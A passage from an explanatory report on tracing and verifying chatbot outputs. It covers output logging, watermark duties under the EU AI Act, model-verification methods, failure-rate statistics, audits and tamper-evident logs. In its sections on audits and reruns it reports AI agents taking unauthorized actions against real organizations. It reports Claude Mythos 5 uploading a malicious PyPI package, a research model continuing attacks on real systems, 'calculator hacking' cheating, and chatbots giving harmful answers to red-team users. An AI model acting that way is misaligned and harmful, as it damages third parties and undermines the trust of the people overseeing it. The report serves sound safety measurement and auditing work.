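A company that keeps a record of its outputs can search it for the disputed one. Bontcheva and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. Logging keeps an exact, searchable copy and suits text. Fingerprinting keeps a short description and suits images and sound because, unlike an ordinary hash, the fingerprint still matches after small changes such as cropping or compressing a picture.

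An exact search has few false matches on a long text, but it fails if the user retyped "twenty" as "20". A looser search would still find the answer, but it might also treat "Take two tablets" and "Take twenty tablets" as the same text. The company should use a loose search to find the closest stored answer and then compare the two word by word. The comparison can reveal an edit that a watermark detector would miss.

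Searching for a short answer produces too many matches. In the earlier example, about 900 of a million users got "twenty". A search for that word would find all 900, as well as correct answers to other questions. The company would need to know when the answer was given, or to which account, to pick out the right one.

A failed search proves little if the company deleted the answer or never stored it. Only the company can run the search, and it may prefer not to find anything.

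### What EU law requires since December 2, 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

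In guidelines from July, the European Commission (2026) makes clear that marks must come with a way for people to detect them. It lists logging and fingerprints among the possible techniques but doesn't require companies to keep a full history of each output.

The guidelines also don't require companies to mark single words and similarly short outputs, source code, or an AI agent's reasoning and web requests, all of which an investigator might want to trace. If an agent deletes a customer's files through a web browser, that action may therefore carry no mark.

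Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign must prove that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories of the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

| Output | What the code requires |
|---|---|
| Images, audio, video, and text in a file such as a PDF | Signed metadata and a watermark |
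| Plain text longer than 200 tokens | A watermark |
| Plain text shorter than 200 tokens | No watermark |

The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, considers it the only technology that meets the requirements for signed metadata. The 200-token limit is about 700 characters of English by Anthropic's estimate for Claude, so many chatbot answers fall below it, including one as short as "Take twenty tablets".

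The code doesn't require companies to store their outputs. The first draft called for fingerprinting or logging "where necessary", according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The final version makes both optional and treats neither as sufficient on its own. A company that logs outputs for this purpose must let users control what it stores and for how long, and must delete the logs once that purpose is served. Bontcheva and colleagues add that this creates no general commitment to keep users' prompts. A company could therefore have a record of the answer "twenty" but not of the question, which may have been about 50 mg tablets. The AI Act's record-keeping duties for high-risk systems are separate.

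The code is more useful to an investigator who has a marked output. Journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and regulators can use the companies' detectors free of charge and without a limit on requests. For plain text, companies may restrict the detector to verified experts such as these, because the results are less reliable. Anyone who checks an output can download a signed, timestamped result that includes a hash of the output. An investigator should always download it, because the company must delete the submitted text immediately after the check.

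Companies may replace a detector only with one that still recognizes older marks, so an investigator should be able to check an output years later. But the marks may not identify which version of the model produced it. The code encourages companies to include the system's name, the company's name and the time in the metadata, but lets them decide whether to add the model version. Signatories have until February 2, 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Until then, someone with an unidentified text may have to try each company's detector.

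### Checking a text against the model

Token-DiFR, the method that Karvonen and colleagues developed for checking a provider's work, needs no mark in the text. It does need the model's weights, the complete input, the sampling settings and the seed. The verifier then takes these steps:

1. Feed the input and the recorded answer into a trusted copy of the model. At each position, the copy computes its scores from the recorded text up to that point.
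2. Use the seed to recreate the random noise that the sampling software added to the scores.
3. Find the token with the largest total, which is the one the trusted copy would have chosen.
4. Subtract the recorded token's total from the largest total.
5. Average these gaps over many tokens and compare the result with the average for honest runs.

The gap for one token is:

gap = (sᵥ + T · gᵥ) − (sᵣ + T · gᵣ)

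Here v is the verifier's choice and r is the recorded token. As before, s is a token's score, g is its noise and T is the temperature. The gap is zero if the verifier would have chosen the recorded token.

In the earlier example with seed 41, "two" had a total of 10.4 and "twenty" had 2.5. If the user's transcript contains "twenty", the gap is 7.9, which suggests that somebody changed the word or that the verifier has the wrong seed or input. With seed 42, "twenty" had the largest total, 10.2, so the same transcript gives a gap of zero. The method can also expose a dishonest company. If the model wrote "twenty" with seed 42 and the company changed its record to "two", which had a total of 9.4, the gap is 0.8.

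Because the verifier never generates a new answer, one mismatch can't change the rest of the text, as it can in a replay. Verification is also faster, since a model often processes finished text three to five times as fast as it writes new text. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

Whether a gap is suspicious depends on the hardware. The table shows how large the gaps were when honest systems ran the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B and the verifier used an Nvidia H200 chip.

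| Share of honest tokens with a larger gap | Original text from an H200 | Original text from an older A100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 4.02 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.91 | 6.53 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.42 | 9.13 |

On matching chips, the company's gap of 0.8 would be rare, and the user's gap of 7.9 would be extraordinary. With the A100, a 400-token answer would often contain at least one gap of 0.8 by chance. Other parts of the setup matter too. When four A100s shared the work, the gap at the 1-in-1,000 level was only 0.75. The verifier should therefore measure honest gaps on the company's exact setup.

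Sampling software often filters out unlikely tokens before the draw, and rounding can put a borderline token on the wrong side of the filter. The verifier then gives that token the largest possible gap. The table leaves out these tokens, which made up about one in 900 genuine tokens with the A100. If they occurred independently, more than a third of genuine 400-token answers would contain at least one. The toothache example assumes no filter. The filter in these tests kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, so it would have removed "twenty".

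### How much text the check needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether Token-DiFR could detect a provider that had secretly altered the model or its settings. One alteration was 4-bit quantization, which stores each weight in a quarter of the usual number of bits. They measured success by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a batch of tokens from the altered system scores higher than a batch from an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

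| Tokens in the batch | 4-bit quantization | Wrong seed | Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.528 | 0.569 | 0.501 |
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.871 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 0.978 | >0.999 | 0.528 |
| 300 | >0.999 | 1.000 | 0.556 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

These results are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. With 300 tokens, the method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly, though its score fell to 0.977 when only performance with fewer than 1% false alarms was counted. With a single token, it was barely better than guessing. When the model was altered only slightly, often more than 95% of tokens were the same as the original model's, so most tokens don't help identify which version produced them. The method might link a long answer to one version of a model, but it can't do this for an answer as short as "Take twenty tablets".

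The verifier also needs the exact input, including any hidden instructions. Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that sold access to Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's output was close to that of the original model, and SiliconFlow's matched the compressed version it advertised. Output from Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, probably in large part because they used an older system prompt and chat format. In a dispute over a transcript, a missing system prompt could make a genuine answer look forged.

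Without the seed, the verifier can only calculate how likely the model was to write the text. Detecting quantization this way takes roughly five to ten times as much text to work as well as it does with the seed, and a dishonest provider can defeat the check by adjusting the temperature. The calculation also can't confirm a single rare word, because the model's chance of writing "twenty" is one in 1,100 whether the user received that answer or invented it. At a temperature of zero, the verifier doesn't need a seed.

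The tests also didn't cover speculative decoding, which some services use. In this method, a small model proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or replaces them. To check an answer produced this way, the company would have to record whether each token was accepted or replaced.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal calculations

Before a model scores the possible next tokens, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. They contain far more information than the token it finally picks. Activation-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, saves a compressed version of them:

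fingerprint = P × a

Here a is the list of activations for one token, often more than 4,000 numbers, and P is a random matrix that reduces them to as few as two. The company saves the fingerprint while the model is writing. The verifier later runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model, computes its own fingerprint with the same matrix and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. A large distance means the calculations differed.

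This method detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from only two tokens, and it needs no sampling seed. TOPLOC, an earlier method, saves the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. In tests with a milder form of compression, Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC needed 1.8 to 2 times as much data to reach an AUC of 0.9999.

Neither method checks how the software chose the words, so both have the weakness described earlier. A company that had replaced "twenty" with "two" in its records could run the model over the altered answer and save fingerprints that match it. Karvonen and colleagues say matching fingerprints prove only "reconstructability", meaning that the text is consistent with the model.

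The fingerprints are more convincing if the company gave an independent timestamping service a hash of them, together with the answer, before anyone complained, because the company could no longer replace them unnoticed. If a user later edited "two" to "twenty", the calculations for the edited answer would stop matching the saved fingerprints at that word.

### Proofs that keep the weights secret

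An outsider can't use any of these checks on ChatGPT or Claude, because each requires a copy of the weights. But if the company has published a cryptographic commitment to its model, it can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that that model produced a certain result from a certain input, without revealing the weights.

These proofs are extremely slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B, a very small model by current standards. Another took 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds of preparation. The TOPLOC paper estimates that, at those speeds, a 2,000-token answer would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving.

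At 2,646 seconds per token, proving a five-token answer would take less than four hours, which a court could wait for, although a modern chatbot's model would take much longer. The arithmetic is a bigger obstacle. According to Guo and colleagues, existing systems of this kind work only with whole numbers, which is inefficient on modern chips. A company that used floating-point arithmetic to answer the user would be proving a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the answer.

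IMMACULATE, the auditing system from Guo and colleagues, compares the scores behind each of the model's choices with those from an ideal, full-precision version of the model that makes the same choices. Rounding produces smaller differences than a cheaper model would, so the company doesn't have to reproduce its calculation exactly. The company proves how large the differences were for a small random sample of requests. This reduced the service's throughput by about 1%.

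But IMMACULATE is designed to catch companies that cheat on at least 10% of requests to save money, not one that rewrites a single embarrassing transcript. Guo and colleagues also discuss chips with a protected area that can confirm which software is running inside it. Using this protection slows a model by about 20% on Nvidia's H100, and the company must have suitable hardware in place before the model generates the answer.

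| Method | Reported cost | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | No extra work while writing; the verifier runs the text through the model once | The tokens are close to what this model would choose with this seed |
| Activation-DiFR | 0.4 to 30 bytes per token, depending on model and chips | The text and the saved calculations fit this model |
| TOPLOC | 0.75 to 54 bytes per token for the same accuracy | The text and the saved calculations fit this model |
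| IMMACULATE | About 1% of throughput | The company is probably not cheating on a large share of requests |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Many minutes per token on small models | The committed model carried out this calculation on this input |

### Using these checks on a user's transcript

Researchers tested these tools for a purpose other than authenticating a user's transcript. Karvonen et al. and Guo et al. wanted to know whether a provider was running the model it had promised. Their experiments changed the model or its settings but not the text, so the reported error rates don't measure the chance of mistaking a forged screenshot for a real one.

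For the 300-token Token-DiFR result, Karvonen and colleagues drew the tokens at random from answers to about 2,000 prompts. A single 300-token answer could give a different result, because it has one subject and one style, and a problem in one part can affect the next.

Averaging the gaps can also hide a forgery. In the toothache example, changing "two" to "twenty" created a gap of 7.9. In a 400-token answer, this raises the average by only 0.02, about the same as the average for genuine text from the A100. An investigator should therefore look at the disputed word separately, and at the words after it, because the model might have continued differently if it had written "twenty".

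The investigator should test the method on the system in dispute before relying on the result. The company could supply several thousand genuine answers of similar length, with their seeds and full inputs. The investigator would change one important word in half of them, then measure how often the method catches the changes and how often it wrongly flags an unaltered answer. The seed and hidden instructions for the disputed transcript must come from records the company made at the time, as in a replay.

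## Measuring how often a failure occurs

Linking an answer to a model doesn't show how often the model gives such answers. A tester can measure this by asking the same question many times, randomly sampling a new answer each time, and counting the failures. The tester doesn't need to reproduce the original answer.

Repeating a request can reveal failures that a single answer misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. With one answer per request, always choosing the most likely token, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%.

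### How many tries a test needs

In the earlier example, "twenty" appeared about once in 1,100 answers. Suppose the rate is one in 1,000, to keep the numbers round. If the tries are independent and each fails with probability p, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k failures in n tries:

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The fraction counts the ways to place k failures among n tries. For zero failures the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one is:

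P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears in one of every 1,000 answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A company that asked the toothache question 100 times would probably see only correct answers. It would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. But if users ask the question ten million times, about 10,000 of the answers will be "twenty".

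Now suppose a tester collects 3,000 answers and finds three failures. The estimated rate is 0.1%, but with so few failures, luck matters a great deal. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. One common version, the Clopper–Pearson interval, sets its limits like this:

- At the lower limit, a test would find three or more failures only 2.5% of the time.
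- At the upper limit, a test would find three or fewer failures only 2.5% of the time.

For three failures in 3,000 tries, the interval runs from 0.02% to 0.29%, or about one in 4,800 to one in 340. Ten failures in 10,000 tries give the same 0.1% estimate but a narrower interval, 0.05% to 0.18%.

If the tester finds no failures, the true rate may still be above zero. By the rule of three, a quick estimate, it could plausibly be as high as 3/n after n clean tries. At that rate, the chance of n clean tries is about 5%.

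| Tries | Chance of at least one failure if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | Highest plausible rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.03% |

The shortcut doesn't work for very small tests, so the figure for three tries comes from the exact formula. A company that reports 100 tries without a failure has ruled out only failure rates above about 3%, and a 3% rate would mean 300,000 failures in ten million queries.

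### When the sums mislead

These formulas assume that the tries are independent. Tries from the same account may be related, because the chatbot can remember earlier chats. Statisticians correct for this by calculating how many independent tries the test is worth:

effective tries = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of tries per account, and r measures how similar results from the same account are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose a tester makes 100 tries from each of 30 accounts, 3,000 in total, and r is 0.05. Those tries give about as much information as 500 independent ones. If none of them fail, the highest plausible failure rate is about 0.6%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 tries were independent.

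The wording of the question can matter even more. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of their requests, 25 times each, without trying to trick the target models. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst rewording. Suppose 1% of people asking about a toothache use a wording that fails 5% of the time, while everyone else uses one that fails once in 10,000. The overall failure rate is then about 0.06%, six times what a tester would find using only the usual wording.

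The model may also change during or after the test. If the company fixes the fault halfway through, the tester's figure averages the failure rates of two systems, so a tester should finish quickly. NewsGuard, which audits how chatbots handle false news claims, warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that repeating an audit weeks later will probably produce different outputs.

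Large tests usually need an AI model to judge the answers, and its mistakes can swamp a rare failure. The rate it reports is:

measured rate = p × c + (1 − p) × f

Here c is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f is the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags. If the true rate is 0.1%, c is 95% and f is 0.5%, the judge will report a rate of about 0.6%, and 84% of the answers it flags will be correct. Someone should read every flagged answer, as well as a random sample of the rest to find failures the judge missed.

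A failure rate applies only to the kinds of prompts tested. NewsGuard uses innocent questions, leading questions and requests from people trying to spread falsehoods. It reasonably defends the last two as things real users do, but the combined rate depends on the mix. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot fails on 5% of innocent questions, 15% of leading questions and 40% of malicious requests. An equal mix gives a combined rate of 20%. If real prompts are 90% innocent, 8% leading and 2% malicious, the rate is 6.5%.

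### A Canadian audit of four chatbots

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a study from McGill University, tested whether ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI protect users from harms covered by Bill C-34, a proposed Canadian online safety law. The tests took place in May and June 2026 and covered ten kinds of harmful output, including encouragement of self-harm and help with terrorism, each in English and French.

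The researchers tested seven systems: all four consumer websites, and the API of every product except Meta AI, which didn't have a public one. This gave 140 combinations of system, language and harmful output. For each combination, they ran three conversations of up to 20 turns in which an AI model played a determined user seeking the harmful content. Another AI model, from a company outside the audit, scored each reply from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a failure if any reply scored at least 0.75, which they treated as full compliance.

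The products failed in 145 of the 420 conversations, or 35%. The rates for individual systems were very different:

| System | Failures in 60 conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini website | 40 | 67% |
| Gemini API | 37 | 62% |
| ChatGPT API | 37 | 62% |
| ChatGPT website | 23 | 38% |
| Claude website | 4 | 7% |
| Meta AI website | 3 | 5% |
| Claude API | 1 | 2% |

Of the seven systems, ChatGPT's website came closest to the pooled rate of 35%. Steel and colleagues warn that the pooled rate depends on which systems they included. Without Claude's two systems, it would have been 47%. They also say that their simulated user was not naively asking for information, so the 35% doesn't estimate how often ordinary Canadians receive harmful answers.

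Pooling caused the same problem in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations, a pooled rate of 8%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs. The rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and about 1% for all the other models combined.

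The Canadian results for individual harms are much less certain than the large differences between systems. With three conversations per combination, even three refusals are compatible with a failure rate of 63%. In 27% of the combinations, the product failed in some conversations but not others. Part of this variation came from the simulated user, which wrote new messages each time, and not from the chatbots' own randomness.

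Failure rates can also differ between a chatbot's website and its API. ChatGPT's website mostly used a smaller model than the researchers tested through the API, so they couldn't tell whether the website's lower failure rate came from extra safeguards or from the model. They also reused accounts on the websites. They found no sign in the transcripts that the chatbots remembered earlier tests, but couldn't rule out a hidden effect.

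Google released a new Gemini model during the audit, and the researchers repeated the API tests on it. The overall failure rate hardly changed, from 58% to 62%, but it hid large changes in opposite directions on individual topics. Failures on self-harm fell from 10 of 12 conversations to 4 of 12, while failures on cyberbullying rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6.

The API calls for the whole audit cost about $42, not counting the university computer that ran the simulated user. An auditor using the APIs could therefore afford far more than three conversations per combination.

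### Restarting from a saved point

A company can get more realistic prompts by starting from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this before it releases a model:

1. Choose random ChatGPT conversations and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each one off after a user's message.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
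4. Use an AI grader to count how many replies contain each kind of failure.

After release, OpenAI compared its predictions with the real rates. For failures whose rate had changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 84% of the time. On the types of failure that could be compared, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. Such prompts are useful for finding failures but poor at predicting how common those failures will be.

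The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools behaved. They also found that assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well overall, because many had barely changed.

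Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but the method still gave useful, though weaker, predictions with WildChat, a public collection of chats. An investigator could apply it to the toothache case by restoring the user's conversation up to the question and generating thousands of new replies.

Investigators can also rerun an agent from the middle of a task. In 2026, Anthropic investigated several tests in which its models had broken into real systems. One internal research model had stopped its attack after realizing that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran it from saved points in the transcript, the model continued the attack most of the time. Anthropic concluded that the decision to stop may have been luck.

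In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Anthropic reran the test from just before the model committed to that plan. The model acted outside the test environment in about 45% of the reruns, so its original decision was neither rare nor inevitable.

These reruns measure how often the model acts badly once it has reached a particular point. To get the overall rate, an investigator must also know how often it gets there:

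overall rate = (chance of reaching the point) × (chance of the action from there)

If an agent reaches such a point in one of every 200 tasks and then acts badly 45% of the time, it will fail in this way in about one of every 440 tasks.

Anthropic couldn't recreate the original environment exactly. For longer reruns, a Claude model had to make up the replies that websites and other tools would have given, and AI graders classified the results. Anthropic is therefore more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. It also notes that extra reruns from the same point add little precision because their results are closely related. Restarting from many different points, or from several original runs, gives better evidence.

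### Estimating failures too rare to count

If a chatbot gave a fatal dose once in a billion answers, a tester would need to sample about three billion answers for a 95% chance of seeing one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes ordinary sampling as infeasible for rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Researchers have developed several other ways to estimate such low rates.

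Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal calculations so that it fails more often, collect answers from the altered version, and correct for the alteration:

estimated rate = (1 / k) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

Here k is the number of answers, p(x) is the original model's probability of writing answer x, and q(x) is the altered model's. The last term, h(x), is 1 if x is harmful and 0 otherwise.

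Suppose the original model writes "twenty" with a probability of 0.001 and the altered one with a probability of 0.2. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 will be "twenty". Each counts as 0.001 / 0.2, or 0.005 of a failure, so the total is 0.5 failures in 500 answers, or one in 1,000. If the tester had collected 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have had a 61% chance of seeing no failures.

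Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. But their method requires the models' weights, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude.

The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that the original does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose the original model's failures are split equally between "twenty" and "20", but the altered one almost never writes "20". Most tests will then contain no "20", and their estimates will be half the true rate. Occasionally a "20" will turn up and count as a huge number of failures, making the estimate far too high.

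*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal signals to find partial answers that seem to be heading for a failure, and devotes more of its samples to continuing them. This doesn't alter the model, but it still requires access to the model's internals.

An outsider who can only send prompts and read answers could use RareTrap to estimate how often a rare failure occurs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) tested it on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. RareTrap splits a rare failure into a series of more common steps. If 10% of prompts lead to an answer of at least four tablets, 10% of those lead to at least ten, and 10% of those lead to at least twenty, the rate of answers of at least twenty tablets is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one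 in 1,000. At each step, the software searches for new prompts close to the worst ones so far.

Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 answers, but they measured excessively long or repetitive answers rather than dangerous advice. Their software generated the prompts from another model's vocabulary, and they say the results don't estimate how common a failure is in real use. They always chose the most likely token, so the method as tested would miss a failure like "twenty" that depends on sampling a less likely token.

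Testers can also extrapolate from a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each prompt in a small set was to cause a failure, then used the ten riskiest to predict the risk of the worst prompt in a much larger set. When it used 900 prompts to make predictions about 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That may be accurate enough for a company deciding whether to delay a release, but a court calculating how many users a fault had harmed would need more precision.

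### Why testers must keep every attempt

A tester who keeps only the failures can prove that they occurred, but not how often. Three saved failures could come from 30 tries or from 3,000, a hundredfold difference in the failure rate.

The tester should also decide on the number of tries in advance. A tester who sees the first failure on the 40th try and stops there might report a rate of one in 40. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a failure will turn up within 40 tries about 4% of the time, so with enough testers, somebody will get this result and publish it. The tester should also explain why any tries were discarded. In the Canadian audit, about 42% of attempted conversations were unusable, mostly because the simulated user made mistakes such as writing in the wrong language. That is a fair reason to exclude a conversation because it doesn't depend on how the chatbot answered.

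Lawyers have argued over unreported attempts. When the New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, it attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from its articles. In a court filing two months later, OpenAI said that the newspaper had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" and had fed the model parts of the articles. If there were 50,000 attempts, the examples would represent a rate of one in 500 for prompts of that kind, which few ordinary users would write. OpenAI was therefore disputing how common such outputs were, not whether they had appeared. ChatGPT's logs could show what real users received, and the two sides later fought over access to them.

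In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors sued OpenAI over the use of their books to train ChatGPT. OpenAI asked for their negative tests, in which ChatGPT had not reproduced or summarized the books. As Lawler and colleagues explain, a magistrate judge granted the request in 2024. US law usually protects material that a party prepares for a lawsuit, but the magistrate judge found that the authors had given up this protection by putting many of their test results in the complaint.

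The district judge later overturned that part of the order. The prompts reflected the plaintiffs' lawyers' thinking about how to question ChatGPT, so the law protected them more strongly. The plaintiffs still had to hand over the prompts and settings behind their published examples, but not the tests that did not produce a failure. A defendant may therefore see how a plaintiff obtained the published failures without learning how many other attempts produced none. Plaintiffs who want to prove a rate will probably have to disclose all their tests anyway, because nobody can check the rate without them.

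In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London had to decide what an image generator's test outputs showed about real use. Getty showed that Stability's software could produce pictures with Getty's watermarks. Stability objected that Getty had used contrived prompts, including captions copied from Getty's own pictures. The court found enough evidence that real users in the UK had received watermarked images from some early versions of the software. It found none for two later versions, and Getty's trademark claim over those versions failed. The judge described the findings in Getty's favor as "extremely limited in scope".

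## What a company's logs can show

An investigator can check the company's log for what the chatbot told a particular user. The log may also include the time, the account and the model version, but engineers have to decide what to log before anyone complains.

### One chatbot request

The table shows an invented log for the toothache question, which the user asked at 20:04 UTC.

| Step | Log entry | What nobody can establish without it |
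|---|---|---|
| Question arrives | 20:04:07, account 5512, chat 88, full text of the question | Whether the user typed 500 mg or 50 mg |
| Software adds context | System prompt version 112, two saved memories | Whether a hidden instruction or a memory caused the error |
| Search runs | Address and full text of one web page | Whether the page contained the mistake |
| Model receives the input | Model version, serving software, temperature 1, seed 42 | Which version answered, and how to replay the answer |
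| Model writes | "Take twenty tablets" | What the model wrote before any filter acted |
| Filter checks the answer | Medical filter version 9, risk score 0.31, limit 0.50, allowed | Whether the filter misjudged the answer or never ran |
| App displays the answer | 20:04:09, "Take twenty tablets" | What the user saw |

The log should include both the model's original answer and the answer shown to the user, because a filter can replace the original before it is displayed. A company that stores only the original may have a record of dangerous advice that no user saw, while the displayed answer alone may not reveal a fault that the model still has.

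Version numbers are useful only if the company keeps what they refer to. An investigator who learns that the chatbot used system prompt version 112 needs the text of version 112.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, recommends logging most of these items, including where the software displayed or used each output. It doesn't mention the temperature or the seed. *AUDITA*, a 2026 design for auditing groups of agents, includes a seed and a hash of the model. *AUDITA* credits the idea to an earlier system that logged a program's inputs and random choices.

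Losing the text of an answer is worse than losing the seed. The company can't replay the answer exactly without the seed, but the stored text still proves that the chatbot gave it. If the text is missing, the other entries show only that the user asked something at 20:04. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests storing a hash or a redacted copy if full prompts are too sensitive. Redaction protects privacy, but software that masks every number would also remove "500 mg".

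A company that keeps only the conversations its filters block loses all record of the failures its filters miss, which is the evidence it needs most. In this example the filter allowed "twenty", so the company would have deleted the answer. It also couldn't have calculated how common such answers were.

### One agent task

An agent may take thousands of actions in a single task, and investigators need to know how each led to the next. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. On March 6, the agent emails a document to a press address.

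Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight things to record for each action. For that email, they would be:

- the action the model proposed, including the recipient and the document
- the rules that checked the action, with their version and verdict
- the person who approved it, the message that person saw, and the time
- the exact command that the software ran
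- the result, such as the mail server's reply
- the documents and earlier results that the agent had used
- the versions of the agent and its tools
- any other agent that had requested the email, and its authority to do so

In Zhao's example, the agent's log shows that a user confirmed the email in the chat window. But the firm's policy requires an approval from a separate server, and that server has no record of one. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy.

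Nobody can tell for another email, because the agent's log lacks the identifier that would link it to the other records, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving to new storage.

Even a log that follows official guidance may leave out essential information. Zhao points to a draft internet standard that lists seven minimum fields for agents' logs. These fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient, so an entry could read only "send email".

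Separate fields also make a long log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched synthetic logs for safety-rule decisions. Every result from a search by field was relevant, compared with about one in 77 from a plain text search.

The logs omit the model's reasoning text by design, partly for privacy and partly because AI developers' contracts may forbid customers from logging it. This is a real loss, since Anthropic relied heavily on reasoning text when it investigated its own incidents in 2026.

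### How a hash chain exposes a change

A company facing a claim for liver damage has a reason to change "twenty" to "two" in its log. A hash chain can expose the change because each new hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version that adds the number of tablets to the previous hash, multiplies the result by 7 and keeps the last two digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash. The log holds the answers to three users, and somebody later alters the second answer.

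| Entry | Original answer | Original hash | Altered answer | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (0 + 2) × 7 = 14 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 20 | (14 + 20) × 7 = 238, so 38 | 2 | (14 + 2) × 7 = 112, so 12 |
| 3 | 2 | (38 + 2) × 7 = 280, so 80 | 2 | (12 + 2) × 7 = 98 |

If the forger changes only the answer, anyone who recalculates the second hash gets 12 instead of the stored 38. If the forger also replaces 38 with 12, the third hash should be 98, but the log still has 80. The forger can also replace 80 with 98, and the altered chain will then look consistent.

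Anyone who wrote down the last hash, 80, before the alteration can still prove that the log has changed. The company should therefore regularly send its latest hash to an independent party. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that people still have to trust the company if it runs the protected log alone.

### Checking one entry without seeing the rest

To check the toothache answer against the last hash in this chain, an investigator would need every later entry, including other people's conversations. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, A to D, it works like this:

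1. The company computes the hash of each entry.
2. It hashes the hashes of A and B together, and does the same for C and D.
3. It hashes those two results together. The final hash, called the root, covers all four entries.
4. It sends the root to an independent party.

To prove later that B was in the log, the company gives the investigator B itself, the hash of A, and the combined hash of C and D. The investigator recalculates the root from these and compares it with the one the independent party holds. The company doesn't have to show anyone A, C or D. For a log of about a million entries, the investigator needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

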